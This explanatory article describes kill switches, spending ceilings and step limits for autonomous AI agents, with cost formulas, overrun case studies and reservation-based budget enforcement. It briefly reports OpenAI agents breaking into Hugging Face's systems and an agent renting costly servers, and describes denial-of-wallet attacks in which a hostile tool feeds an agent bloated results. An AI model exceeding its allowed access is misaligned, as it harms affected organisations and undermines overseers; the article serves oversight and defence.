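# Kill switches and hard budget ceilings for autonomous AI systems

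## What kill switches and budget ceilings are

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to repair software, sort customer requests and install updates. Each choice costs money because the company that runs the model charges for the text going in and out. Each choice can also change things outside the program, such as files or customer accounts. A budget ceiling is a limit on money or some other quantity. Once the agent reaches it, further calls to the model fail automatically. A kill switch lets someone halt the agent at once, for any reason.

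### One run of an agent

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts (a test here is a short program that checks whether other code works). The agent program sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use. The model returns a request to run the tests. The program runs them, three fail, and it sends the model the output along with all the earlier text. The model then returns a request to read two files, and the program adds their contents and calls the model again. On this third call, the model requests an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. On the fourth call, the model replies that it has fixed the bug, and the run ends because the reply contains no tool request.

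A run is one execution of an agent on one task. A step is one model call plus any tool use it triggers, so this run had four steps. Anthropic calls a step a "turn". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anyone who sets a "maximum number of turns" needs to know which meaning the product uses.

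The loop normally ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool. It doesn't check time, money or progress. Anthropic writes, "Without limits, the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own". The company considers this fine for narrow tasks but warns that open-ended requests, like "improve this codebase", can lead to long runs. Fixing failing tests is finished when the tests pass, but there is no clear point at which a codebase has been improved enough.

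The amount of text a model can take in during one call (its context window) does not limit the length of a run. When the text nears the maximum, the agent programs of both companies replace the older part with a summary and carry on, a process called compaction. Anthropic notes that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive the summary, so a user's instruction to "give up after ten attempts" in the first message could disappear partway through the run. Blocking a tool does not end the run either. The model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

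Long runs also get more expensive per step, because the program resends the accumulated text with each call. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens (a token is the unit in which providers bill text, roughly a short word or part of one) and every step adds 1,000. Ten steps then send 145,000 tokens, and a hundred steps send 5.95 million, about 41 times as much for ten times the steps. Bolin acknowledges this growth and explains the main remedy, caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the text. Caching makes the repeated text much cheaper to process but does not end the run.

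Some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of the task, and each sub-agent runs its own loop. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a hypothetical failure in such a system. A small flaw in coordination leads a group of agents to replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks, so tool calls and messages multiply until they strain the system. This can happen without a malicious agent or a spectacular error, and each step may look reasonable on its own.

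### Ceiling, alert and kill switch

If an agent's loop does not reliably end itself, something outside the loop has to stop it. Providers sell two controls with similar names. A budget alert only sends a message when spending passes a threshold, while a hard ceiling makes the system refuse further calls, whatever the agent does. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both controls. At the configured amount, a spend alert sends a notification and traffic continues, whereas a hard spend limit makes the affected requests fail with an error. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes the same choice between "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement".

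An alert helps only if someone reads it and acts in time. If an agent starts looping at two in the morning and nobody reads the email until eight, the agent will run up six hours of charges.

A setting labelled a "limit" may be a ceiling, which blocks requests, or only an alert, which notifies the customer. OpenAI's project limit may have been each at different times. When OpenAI introduced it, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, quoted the settings page as saying that requests above the monthly amount "will be rejected", which describes a ceiling. A customer later wrote in *Project limits not being respected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that support staff had confirmed the limits were now notification only and the documentation was wrong. If this one user's account is right, the ceiling became an alert while customers still relied on it. OpenAI's current settings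 have a separate switch, "Enforce a hard limit", and the monthly limit doesn't block requests unless that switch is on.

A kill switch stops an agent when a person or a monitoring program judges that it should not continue, whereas a budget ceiling takes effect at a set number. The reason for using a kill switch may have nothing to do with spending. The agent may be emailing the wrong customers, or the operator may want to stop it because nobody understands what it is doing and they need time to find out. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* defines the term as a mechanism that shuts an agent down before it can do more damage.

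People use the term "kill switch" for things of very different scope. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, concerns the developers of the most powerful AI systems. Axios also notes that these systems have no actual red button, because they run across many computers at once.

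Budget ceilings and kill switches have opposite weaknesses, so an operator who can use both should do so. A ceiling works without supervision, but it responds only to the amount spent. It will cut off a useful run that hits the limit one step before finishing, and it will let a harmful run continue as long as that run stays under the limit. A kill switch can stop the harmful run, but only if a person or an automated monitor is watching and correctly decides to stop it in time.

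### The four parts of a stop

Every stop, automatic or manual, needs four parts to work:

- a meter or monitor, which supplies the information. For a ceiling this is a running count of money, tokens, steps or time. For a kill switch it is a person or program that observes the agent's behaviour.
- a rule or a person that decides, on this information, that the agent must stop.
- a cut-off point, the place where the stop takes effect: the agent's own process, the server that runs the model, the passwords and keys the agent uses, or its network connection.
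- a check that the activity has ended.

Google Cloud's spend cap has a fairly clear meter, rule and cut-off point. The meter estimates costs at list prices because actual cost figures can take more than a day to appear. The rule is to stop usage when estimated costs exceed 100% of the budget. The cut-off point is the service that answers the agent's requests, which accepts no new ones for the rest of the month.

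When a person makes the decision, the same parts are further apart. OpenAI changed its procedure after its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, in July 2026. Axios reports that a monitoring program now reads the reasoning the model writes as it works and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff then have to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so an unresolved doubt leads to a pause. Staff also need to know that the decision is theirs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants teams to settle before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

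The check is easy to leave out, because a stop command that returns no error appears to have worked. Under Google Cloud's rules, however, a spending cap can take effect without stopping the agent. Requests already under way run to completion and cost money, and storage and rented computers that the agent set up earlier stay on and keep incurring charges. The billing page shows the cap as "Enforced" throughout, but that status doesn't indicate whether the agent has stopped. The cap lifts automatically at the start of the next month, so if the agent's program is still running and retrying its refused requests, it will begin to get answers again.

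Machine builders have long dealt with this problem. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a means of cutting a machine off from all its energy sources. If an operator cannot check from every accessible point that the energy is still off, it must be possible to lock the isolator in place. The regulation also requires that any energy left in the circuits can drain away without risk to people. Requests already under way pose a similar problem for AI agents, because they can still take effect after the agent is cut off.

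### Emergency stops and dead man's switches

The term "kill switch" comes from machinery. An emergency stop, the large red button on a factory machine, halts the machine as fast as possible when someone presses it, even if that damages the equipment. It has to be designed so that a panicking operator can use it. Engineers treat it as a supplement to guards and other automatic protection because it depends on a person first recognising the danger. A kill switch for an AI agent has the same limitation.

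Hard ceilings also have a mechanical counterpart. European Union rules require lifting machines above a certain capacity to have devices that warn the driver of an overload and prevent dangerous movements. The warning works like an alert and the prevention like a hard ceiling, and a warning alone does not satisfy the rules.

A dead man's switch acts when a signal stops. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and if the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on without anyone having to recognise the emergency or respond to it. The known weakness is that the signal can continue when it should not. In the Waterfall rail disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a fatal heart attack and his weight kept the pedal down. Modern trains therefore also require the driver to respond to a buzzer at intervals.

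The same design works in software. A supervising program can send the agent's program a signal every minute, and the agent's program shuts down if the signal fails to arrive. Credentials that expire work similarly. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them, in comments to IT Brew, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Expiry reliably stops an unattended agent only if a person has to renew the credential, because an agent that can renew its own can keep running.

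These devices also show what a stop mechanism should do when it breaks. In a typical emergency-stop circuit, current flows through the button while the machine runs, and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the machine stops, perhaps needlessly, and someone comes to look. A mechanism fails closed if it blocks the activity when it breaks, and fails open if it lets the activity continue. A button that had to send current to stop the machine would fail open if its wire broke. ("Closed" here refers to a closed gate, which blocks passage, whereas a closed electrical circuit lets current flow.) The European Union requires machine builders to ensure that if a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.

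An agent's budget ceiling has no built-in default for what happens when its meter fails. Suppose the meter keeps its running total in a database, and the database goes down. The program can no longer check how much the agent has spent. It can refuse the next model call and so fail closed, or it can allow the call and fail open, leaving the agent without a ceiling until somebody repairs the database. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt production traffic, meaning services that customers are using at that moment, and a meter that fails closed can cause the same interruption with the budget nearly untouched. For an agent that works unattended, refusing the call is still usually the better choice, because a needless stop loses some hours of work, while unmetered spending overnight has no upper limit. The choice is harder for an agent that answers urgent calls from patients, and its operator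 should make it before the database fails.

### What a ceiling bounds

The obvious purpose of a ceiling is to limit spending. Willison welcomed OpenAI's project limit because it let him put an odd public demonstration online "without risk of accidental bankruptcy" if it became popular. Someone who can afford to lose $50 on an experiment but not $5,000 needs a mechanism that makes the larger loss impossible or at least very unlikely.

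A budget ceiling also limits how long an agent can act without anyone looking. An agent with a ceiling of 30 steps can make at most 30 model calls before it stops and a person has a reason to read what it did. One reply can contain several tool requests, so 30 steps may mean many more than 30 actions. Even so, an agent that misunderstands its task at the third step can make at most 27 more calls before it stops.

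Neither purpose covers the harm that a single action can do. Providers charge for text, and a command that deletes a company's customer database is about as long as one that lists its contents. Anthropic's sample program reports a cost of about three cents for an entire run that repairs failing tests. An agent could delete the database for less than that, in one step, with 99% of its budget unspent. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a malicious insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write to the logs, so it installs the patch and deletes the record that investigators would have needed. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, but no plausible spending limit would have, and a person at a kill switch would have had only seconds to act. For data that an agent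 does need to change, *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), recommends backups on disconnected drives that the agent cannot access.

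## Choosing what to count and where to set the limit

Past overruns are the best guide to what to count toward a ceiling and how high to set it, although there is little public information about them.

### The record of overruns

The largest collection is in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026). Khan, an independent researcher, chose 21 popular agent software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and users report faults in it. Each project either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about runaway costs. He searched the projects' fault reports for words like "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. In 63 of these, which he calls confirmed incidents, a user described an actual overrun between 2023 and April 2026. Most of the other 47 are developers' admissions that their software lacks a working limit, or users' requests for one.

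Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause, including the 47 that are not confirmed incidents. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which an agent or its program repeats a failing action. In 22 entries, the main problem was that users could not see the agent's real cost. Another 13 concern text that piles up in the conversation, 12 concern software with no usable spending limit, and 11 concern agents that split work among sub-agents drawing on one budget.

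The reported losses are modest. The largest, about $2,150 that one user spent by accident, accounts for most of the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it kept summarising its own conversation in a loop. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of the report, but only after someone had lost money. An operator who relies on these fixes instead of setting a ceiling avoids the loss only if another user runs into the fault first.

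A second person relabelled the entries without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed well on whether an entry was a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a developer's statement or a feature request, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). For the cause of each overrun, kappa was only 0.44. The counts by cause are therefore too rough to show that retry loops are twice as common as overgrown conversations. The headline figure of 63 is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a separate grouping that the agreement study did not score. By the labels that the study did score, 82 of the 110 entries are faults.

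The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, as Khan acknowledges. He picked projects partly because they had reports of overspending, then searched for the words such reports contain, and nobody counted the runs that went well. As a check, he looked at 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found likely cases in 12 of them. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it gives no rate per run, and only one person labelled those cases.

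People also overspend without ever filing a fault report. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex repeatedly reviewed the same data on a computer at home while he was travelling. He had never limited the automatic top-ups on his account, so OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, until the bill reached almost $500. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs a software company, spent $1,000 in a weekend because his Claude account refilled itself in steps of $1,000. Many of his staff need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had exempted himself. A prepaid balance is a ceiling of sorts because calls fail when the money runs out, but unlimited automatic top-ups remove it.

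### What to count

No single quantity covers all of these cases. For each kind of limit, the table lists one failure that the limit stops and one that it does not.

| The limit counts | It stops | It lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | An agent that retries a failing command all night | A few steps with enormous prompts |
| Tokens | A conversation that swells with pasted files | A switch to a model with a much higher price per token |
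| Money | A switch to an expensive model | A cheap loop that does damage, or charges on another company's bill |
| Elapsed time | An agent that waits for a reply that never comes | A burst of expensive calls in the first minutes |
| Tool calls | One reply that requests fifty paid searches | A model that writes endlessly without using tools |
| Steps without progress | An agent that rereads the same data | An agent that makes steady progress on the wrong task |
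| Spending per minute | Thousands of calls within an hour | A slow leak that lasts for weeks |

Steps are the easiest to count, and a limit on them works even if the price list is out of date or billing data arrives late. But steps differ greatly in price. One entry in Khan's catalogue describes a component for monitoring the agent that sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. In Khan's own tests, programs that limited only the number of steps spent up to about 14 times the intended amount.

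Tokens track cost more closely, though providers charge different prices for input, output and cached tokens. A money limit accounts for those differences, so the meter needs current prices for every model the agent may call. The limit also has to cover every bill the agent can run up. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports on an agent whose operator asked it to scan a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ran up $6,531 in 24 hours for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Ordering servers uses few tokens, so a limit on model spending alone would probably not have stopped this. The operator needed a limit on the cloud account, or permissions that prevented the agent from renting large servers.

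AWS's customer guide *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends a separate cap on tool calls because each call can incur two charges, one for the tool itself and one for the tokens in the data it returns.

A limit on spending per minute is meant to stop sudden bursts. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case that he credits to a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted value, making over 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. The account is second-hand and the figures are odd. They come to more than $3 a call, which at $4 per million tokens would mean over 800,000 tokens per call, so the bill may have included something besides ordinary model use. If the figures are right, the agent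 spent over $800 a minute, and a limit of $10 a minute would have stopped it within seconds. The same limit would not have stopped Albergotti's agent, which spent around 7 cents a minute on its bad days. It would also allow spending of $14,400 a day, so a rate limit needs to be combined with a limit on total spending.

A limit on steps without progress is closest to what most operators want, but it is the hardest to build because something has to decide what counts as progress. In *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a separate program makes that decision instead of the agent. It checks the result after each attempt at a task, and the run ends if the check shows no change for a set number of attempts in a row. In tests with a limit of ten attempts and a no-progress limit of three, a worker that never made progress stopped after three attempts, and one that made progress four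 times before stalling stopped after seven. Both stopped exactly when the paper's formula predicted.

The worker in that test was a simple script, so the result shows that the counting works, but we can learn little from it about real agents. For an agent that repairs software, the number of failing tests is a reasonable measure of progress. A research task has no such number, and a checker might count any change in the agent's notes as progress. The agent could then keep rewriting its notes until some other limit stopped it.

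For most agents, a money limit with a step limit as a backup is a sensible start. The step limit still works if spending is calculated from a wrong price, and the money limit still works if a giant prompt uses up the budget in a few steps. Other limits are worth adding when the task calls for them, such as a time limit for an agent that waits on other companies' systems.

### How cost grows with the length of a run

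A step limit and a money limit don't rise in proportion to each other, because the program resends the conversation at every step. Suppose the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens. The first call sends *p*, the second *p* + *g*, the third *p* + 2*g*, and so on up to *p* + (*n* − 1)*g* for the last of *n* steps. Added together, the calls send

*np* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use the same formula in a study of attacks on agents' budgets.

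If an agent's first prompt is 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 more, the agent sends a total of 2.7 million input tokens over 50 steps and 40.8 million over 200. At $4 per million tokens, without caching, the input costs $10.80 for 50 steps and $163.20 for 200, about fifteen times as much for four times the steps. Output tokens cost extra.

If a few tasks run out of steps and the team doubles the limit from 50 to 100, the most a run can spend on input rises from $10.80 to $41.60. By contrast, doubling a spending ceiling from $20 to $40 in this example raises the number of steps allowed only from 68 to 98.

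Caching lowers the bill a lot, but the cost still grows much faster than the number of steps. Khan puts the price of reused text at about a tenth of the normal rate for Anthropic's models. If all the earlier text in the example came from the cache, 50 steps would cost about $1.45 and 200 steps about $17.80, roughly twelve times as much, ignoring any fee for storing the text. But a small change near the start of the conversation can prevent reuse, and the 200-step run then costs nine times what the operator expects. A ceiling based on cached runs would cut it off, even though the agent was doing nothing unusual.

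The formula stops applying once the program compacts the conversation. After that, the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps, although each step is expensive because the conversation is already long.

The operator can also reduce *g*, the amount each step adds. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 12 tasks with three ways of handling old tool results: keeping them whole, deleting them, or replacing them with short summaries generated by ordinary code rather than another model call. Across two providers, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. Deleting old results saved money but badly hurt tasks that needed them, and only 2 of the 12 tasks succeeded with each provider. With summaries, 10 succeeded with one provider and 11 with the other.

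### Limits inside limits

A ceiling on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. If a faulty scheduler starts 500 runs overnight, each with a ceiling of $20, together they can spend $10,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. Operators therefore set nested limits for each call, each run, each day, and all of an organisation's agents combined.

AWS recommends a similar arrangement, with limits per cycle of the agent's loop, per task and per day. The cycle limit is for a single runaway loop, the task limit is for work that adds up within one user's request, and the daily limit is for use that stays high even though no single run looks unusual. Khan's catalogue includes a 2-million-token call that a limit on steps would have allowed. A limit on each call, such as a maximum length for the prompt and the answer, would have stopped it.

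Suppose a company has 20 agents and allows $1 per call, $20 per run, $60 per agent per day and $500 per day for the whole fleet. The agents' daily limits add up to $1,200, more than twice the fleet's limit, but this is fine as long as most agents spend much less than their limits. Without a limit per agent, one faulty agent could use up the fleet's $500 by mid-morning and stop the other 19. The $60 limit means it would take nine faulty agents on the same day to do this. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports similar advice from the security company Forcepoint, which recommends separate budgets for each user, team and API key (the code a program uses to identify itself to a provider). Separate keys also let an operator see whose agent is spending and cut off that agent alone.

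When limits overlap, the tightest one should apply. Zhang and colleagues propose letting people lower in the hierarchy tighten a limit but never loosen it. If the company allows $20 for a task, a user could lower the limit to $2 but could not raise it to $50.

Slowing an agent down is milder than stopping it. AWS suggests reducing the rate of calls as a daily budget runs low, so that busy but legitimate agents keep working, and cutting off only runs that have clearly gone wrong. A slowed agent still spends money, so it still needs a hard ceiling.

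### Setting the number

The obvious basis for a limit is the cost of past successful runs. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* describes alarms at two and three standard deviations from normal (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). These may be good alarms, but they make poor ceilings because the cost of agent runs is often lopsided. Suppose 90 of 100 successful runs cost $1 and the other ten, which had harder tasks, cost $9. The average is $1.80 and the standard deviation is $2.40, so the two-deviation line is $6.60. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% of runs would lie above that line. In this example, a ceiling there would cut off all ten of the harder tasks, which may well be the ones people most wanted done.

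A better way to choose a ceiling is to test several against past runs and calculate what each would have cost. A low ceiling cuts good runs short, while a high one lets runaway runs spend more. The table uses invented figures for an agent that makes 1,000 runs a month. Five of these run away and spend up to the ceiling, and each good run cut short costs $30 in staff time and repeated work.

| Ceiling per run | Good runs cut short | Cost of cutting them short | Spent by runaway runs | Total |
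|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50 | $1,500 | $25 | $1,525 |
| $10 | 10 | $300 | $50 | $350 |
| $20 | 3 | $90 | $100 | $190 |
| $40 | 1 | $30 | $200 | $230 |

The $20 ceiling comes out best. Raising the ceiling from $10 to $20 saves seven good runs, worth $210, and loses another $50 to runaways. Raising it to $40 saves only two more good runs and loses another $100. If there were 50 runaways a month instead of five, the $10 ceiling would be cheaper. The number of runaways is usually the hardest figure to find. Operators can't get it from Khan's catalogue, so they have to use their own logs, and for a new agent they will have to guess. In that case, it is better to base the ceiling on how much the operator could stand to lose in one run, and raise it later as evidence comes in.

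Past costs can understate what runs need if an earlier ceiling was already in force. A run that stopped at $10 appears in the log as a $10 run, even if it needed $12 to finish. If many runs end exactly at the limit, the operator has to raise it for a while under supervision to find out how much they needed. Bhardwaj and colleagues track the share of its limit that each run uses. The limit is too low if an agent's good runs regularly use 95% of it, and too high if they never use more than 5%, because a runaway could then spend twenty times the cost of any normal run.

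In the most advanced setup that AWS describes, alarm thresholds update themselves from recent runs. This saves people from resetting alarms by hand, but it is risky for a ceiling. If a fault makes an agent 10% more expensive each week, the ceiling will rise too and never stop the agent. After half a year, a normal run would cost about twelve times as much as at the start. An automatic limit needs a fixed maximum above it that only a person can change.

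### Workflows that redo finished work

So far each run has had one task. Larger jobs are chains of tasks, and in some of them a later task can send work back to an earlier one. For example, if a program keeps failing its tests, the workflow can return to the task that wrote it and start again from there. The workflow has to give each repeated task a new allowance of attempts, because a task with none left can't run. As a result, a limit on each task no longer limits the total number of attempts in the job.

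Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a bound for this case. If *R* is the number of times the workflow may go back, it makes one first pass and at most *R* further ones. In each pass, no task can use more than its own limit of attempts. The total is therefore at most

(1 + *R*) × the sum of the tasks' attempt limits.

Five tasks with four attempts each can use 20 attempts in one pass. If the workflow may go back twice, it can make three passes, for a total of at most 60 attempts. The number of tasks, attempts per task and times the workflow may go back are all in its settings, so a manager can work out the worst case before approving the job.

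An attempt here means one try at a task followed by one check of the result, and it may contain dozens of model calls. A limit on attempts caps spending only if each attempt also has a spending ceiling. With a ceiling of $2 per attempt, the job in the example can spend at most $120 if the checks cost nothing. The proof also assumes that every attempt ends, which a time or step limit on each attempt can guarantee.

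The bound is deliberately loose, as it assumes that every task repeats in every pass. If the five tasks form a line and only the last two repeat, the job can use at most 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the looser bound because a reader can calculate it without tracing which tasks depend on which.

The number *R* has to be a single count for the whole workflow that never resets, even though all the other limits are per task. If each task had its own repair count, and receiving work back reset that count along with the task's attempts, two tasks that could send work back to each other might loop forever. Each time task A failed, it would restore task B's attempts and repairs, and each time B failed, it would restore A's. If both kept failing, the job would never end, although every individual limit would hold. Per-task counts that never reset would end the job eventually,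 but the total number of permitted repairs would grow with the number of tasks.

That count must also survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues' program reads it from a permanent log, because a count held in memory would reset to zero on restart. When they removed this safeguard as a test, the job did not end.

### Inflating an agent's bill on purpose

An outsider can also deliberately drive up an agent's costs, which security researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack. Zhang and colleagues study a version in which the attacker controls a tool the agent already uses, such as a search service. The tool returns long but plausible results that encourage the agent to continue. These results stay in the conversation, so the attack raises both *g* and *n* in the cost formula.

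The attacker receives none of this money and gains only the harm to the victim. The bill keeps growing unless the agent has a ceiling, in which case the attack can use up the budget before the real task is done, and the victim loses the service instead of the money. A ceiling is still better, because the operator knows the largest possible loss in advance. But an attacker can use it to put a company's agents out of action, which is another reason to give each agent its own daily limit.

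The costs in the experiments were small. Of the 69 attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues could price, 51 cost more than 10 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents. They also report that one attack made the model process 14,293 times as much input as its first call contained. The dollar figures are a better guide to the harm than that ratio, which is so large partly because the test sessions began with requests of only two to ten tokens. The costs become serious when an agent handles thousands of sessions a day.

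Zhang and colleagues then tested four limits: on tokens, on how fast the conversation grows, on depth (the number of tool calls, including how many steps in a row may use tools) and on money. They replayed 41 recorded attacks against all four together, at three levels of strictness, and the limits stopped every attack. The growth limit caught most of them. At the middle level, it stops a run if one step adds more than 10,000 tokens, or more than 2,000 tokens when that is also over three times the length of the first prompt. It went off by mistake in only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs.

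A plain limit of 20,000 tokens also stopped all six kinds of attack with no false alarms, but it took 4.7 steps on average, by which point the attack had run up 26% of its cost. A slightly adjusted growth limit took 2.3 steps and acted at 5% of the cost. But an attacker who knows the growth limit can stay just under it. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that added 9,999 tokens per step, and the token limit stopped it at the third step, after about 10 cents. An operator who can manage the extra effort should use both, since the growth limit acts sooner and the token limit doesn't depend on how the attacker spreads out the text.

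These results deserve some caution because a real attacker, unlike a recorded attack, can try again with smaller portions after a limit stops it. Of 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and a provider's size limit had already blocked the other two. Zhang and colleagues have released neither code nor data, citing the risk of misuse, so other researchers can't yet repeat the tests.

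At the middle level, the depth limit allowed five steps in a row with tool calls. It cut short all 60 legitimate workflows in the test, which needed 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that depth counts against a run only when the conversation is also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows and, together with the other limits, still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, they designed it using those same 60 workflows, so it may do worse on new ones.

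Even with that change, a fixed spending cap of 10 cents stopped 7 of the 60 workflows. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a budget that grows with progress. It starts at 10 cents and rises to 13 and then 16 cents when the program running the agent verifies that the agent has reached set milestones. The agent's own claims of progress don't raise it. The agent completed 22 of 24 new tasks with this budget and 13 with the fixed cap. Average spending was higher per task, at 11.3 cents instead of 9.9, but lower per completed task, at roughly 12 cents instead of 18.

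This is good evidence that a 10-cent cap was too low for these tasks. It is weaker evidence for checking milestones, because the growing budget also let the agent spend up to 6 cents more. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed cap of 16 cents, under which the agent might have completed just as many tasks. But every stalled or attacked run could then have spent the full 16 cents without reaching a milestone.

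## Enforcing a spending limit before each call

Many agent programs add the cost of each finished call to a running total and refuse the next call if the total has reached the ceiling. The call that crosses the ceiling always gets through, because its exact cost isn't known until the model has finished writing. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) points out that this holds even when the provider streams the text, since the final token count comes at the end.

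Overshoot is spending above the ceiling before the stop takes effect. An agent that makes one call at a time can overshoot by at most the cost of one call. If an agent with a $10 ceiling has spent $9.99 and its next call costs 80 cents, the run ends at $10.79. Most operators can accept that, but a ceiling that is small compared with the price of a call barely limits spending. The developer behind the blog LinuxJedi gave Claude Code a ceiling of one cent and asked for a 2,000-word essay. The program reported about 8 cents of spending after a single turn, then stopped with a budget error.

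*Budget*, a page in the manual for Docker's agent software, describes the same behaviour. The software compares spending with the limit only between turns, so it doesn't interrupt a model call or a tool that has already started. Docker advises customers to set the limit somewhat below the amount they can't exceed. That is good enough for one agent on a generous budget, but not for many sub-agents spending at the same time.

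### Reserving the cost of a call

To rule out overshoot, a program has to set aside the highest possible cost of a call before making it. Hotels do something similar when they block an amount on a guest's card at check-in and charge the actual bill at the end. For an agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the highest cost of the call. This is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the maximum number of output tokens times the output price. The program chooses that maximum itself and sends it to the provider with the call.
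2. Work out what is left, which is the ceiling minus past charges and minus the reservations of other calls in progress. Refuse the call if the estimate is higher.
3. Otherwise, reserve the estimated amount.
4. Make the call.
5. When the call ends, replace the reservation with the actual charge.

Suppose the ceiling is $10, past calls have cost $9.20, and another call in progress has reserved $0.40, which leaves $0.40 available. The next call has 40,000 input tokens at $4 per million and may produce up to 8,000 output tokens at $20 per million. Each part comes to $0.16, so the program reserves $0.32 and makes the call. The model writes only 1,500 tokens, so the call costs $0.19 and the other $0.13 becomes available again.

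Write *B* for the ceiling, *S* for past charges, *H* for open reservations and *e* for the estimate of the next call. The program makes the call only if

*S* + *H* + *e* ≤ *B*.

Reserving *e* therefore can't push *S* + *H* above *B*, and replacing *e* with a smaller actual charge only lowers the sum. Spending never passes the ceiling as long as no call costs more than its estimate. According to Khan, this requires a token count that is never too low, current prices, and a provider that respects the maximum output and reports usage truthfully.

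Sometimes a call ends without any report of its cost, for example because the connection breaks. The provider may still have done the work and charged for it, so the program should count the whole reservation as spent, as Khan's does for failed calls. *Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs agents, applies a similar rule to any action whose outcome is unknown after a crash. The software must not assume that the action never happened or blindly repeat it. If the program retries a call, the new attempt needs its own reservation.

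When a call's estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget, the program can cap the length of the reply instead of refusing the call. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a software package for agents, limits the next reply to the number of tokens left in the budget. In the example above, if only $0.25 were left, the input would take $0.16 and the remaining $0.09 would pay for 4,500 output tokens. This uses more of the budget, but the limit may cut the reply off in the middle of a tool request, which wastes the call.

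Khan compared reservations with five common setups, giving each a ceiling of 2 cents and an agent that keeps retrying a failing task. Three of the setups, built with LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen (ready-made software for building agents), limited only the number of steps. The other two added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the ceiling in 30 of 30 runs, and the version with reservations never did. Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation per setup. Better evidence comes from his 160 runs at four levels of randomness, in which the version with reservations never exceeded the ceiling and never refused a call by mistake.

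The two setups that added up costs overspent far less than the step limits, which could overspend by many times the ceiling. In a second test with a ceiling of about half a cent, the cost-tracking setups overspent by 5% to 68%, depending on the provider. As expected, the excess came from the last call, which took spending past the ceiling.

### Several sub-agents, one budget

Steps 2 and 3 have to happen as one indivisible operation. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of $10, has spent $9.50, and starts ten sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent reads the total, finds $0.50 left and starts a call that costs $0.40. Each check is correct at the time, but the ten calls together cost $4 and bring the total to $13.50. Reservations alone don't prevent this, because all ten sub-agents can check the total before any of them has reserved anything.

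If the program checks and reserves in one operation, the first sub-agent to arrive reserves its $0.40. That leaves only $0.10, so the program refuses the other nine calls, and the total is $9.90. Programmers usually do this with a lock, which lets only one part of a program use the shared total at a time. The program should hold the lock only while it checks and reserves, because holding it for the whole call would make the ten sub-agents work one after another.

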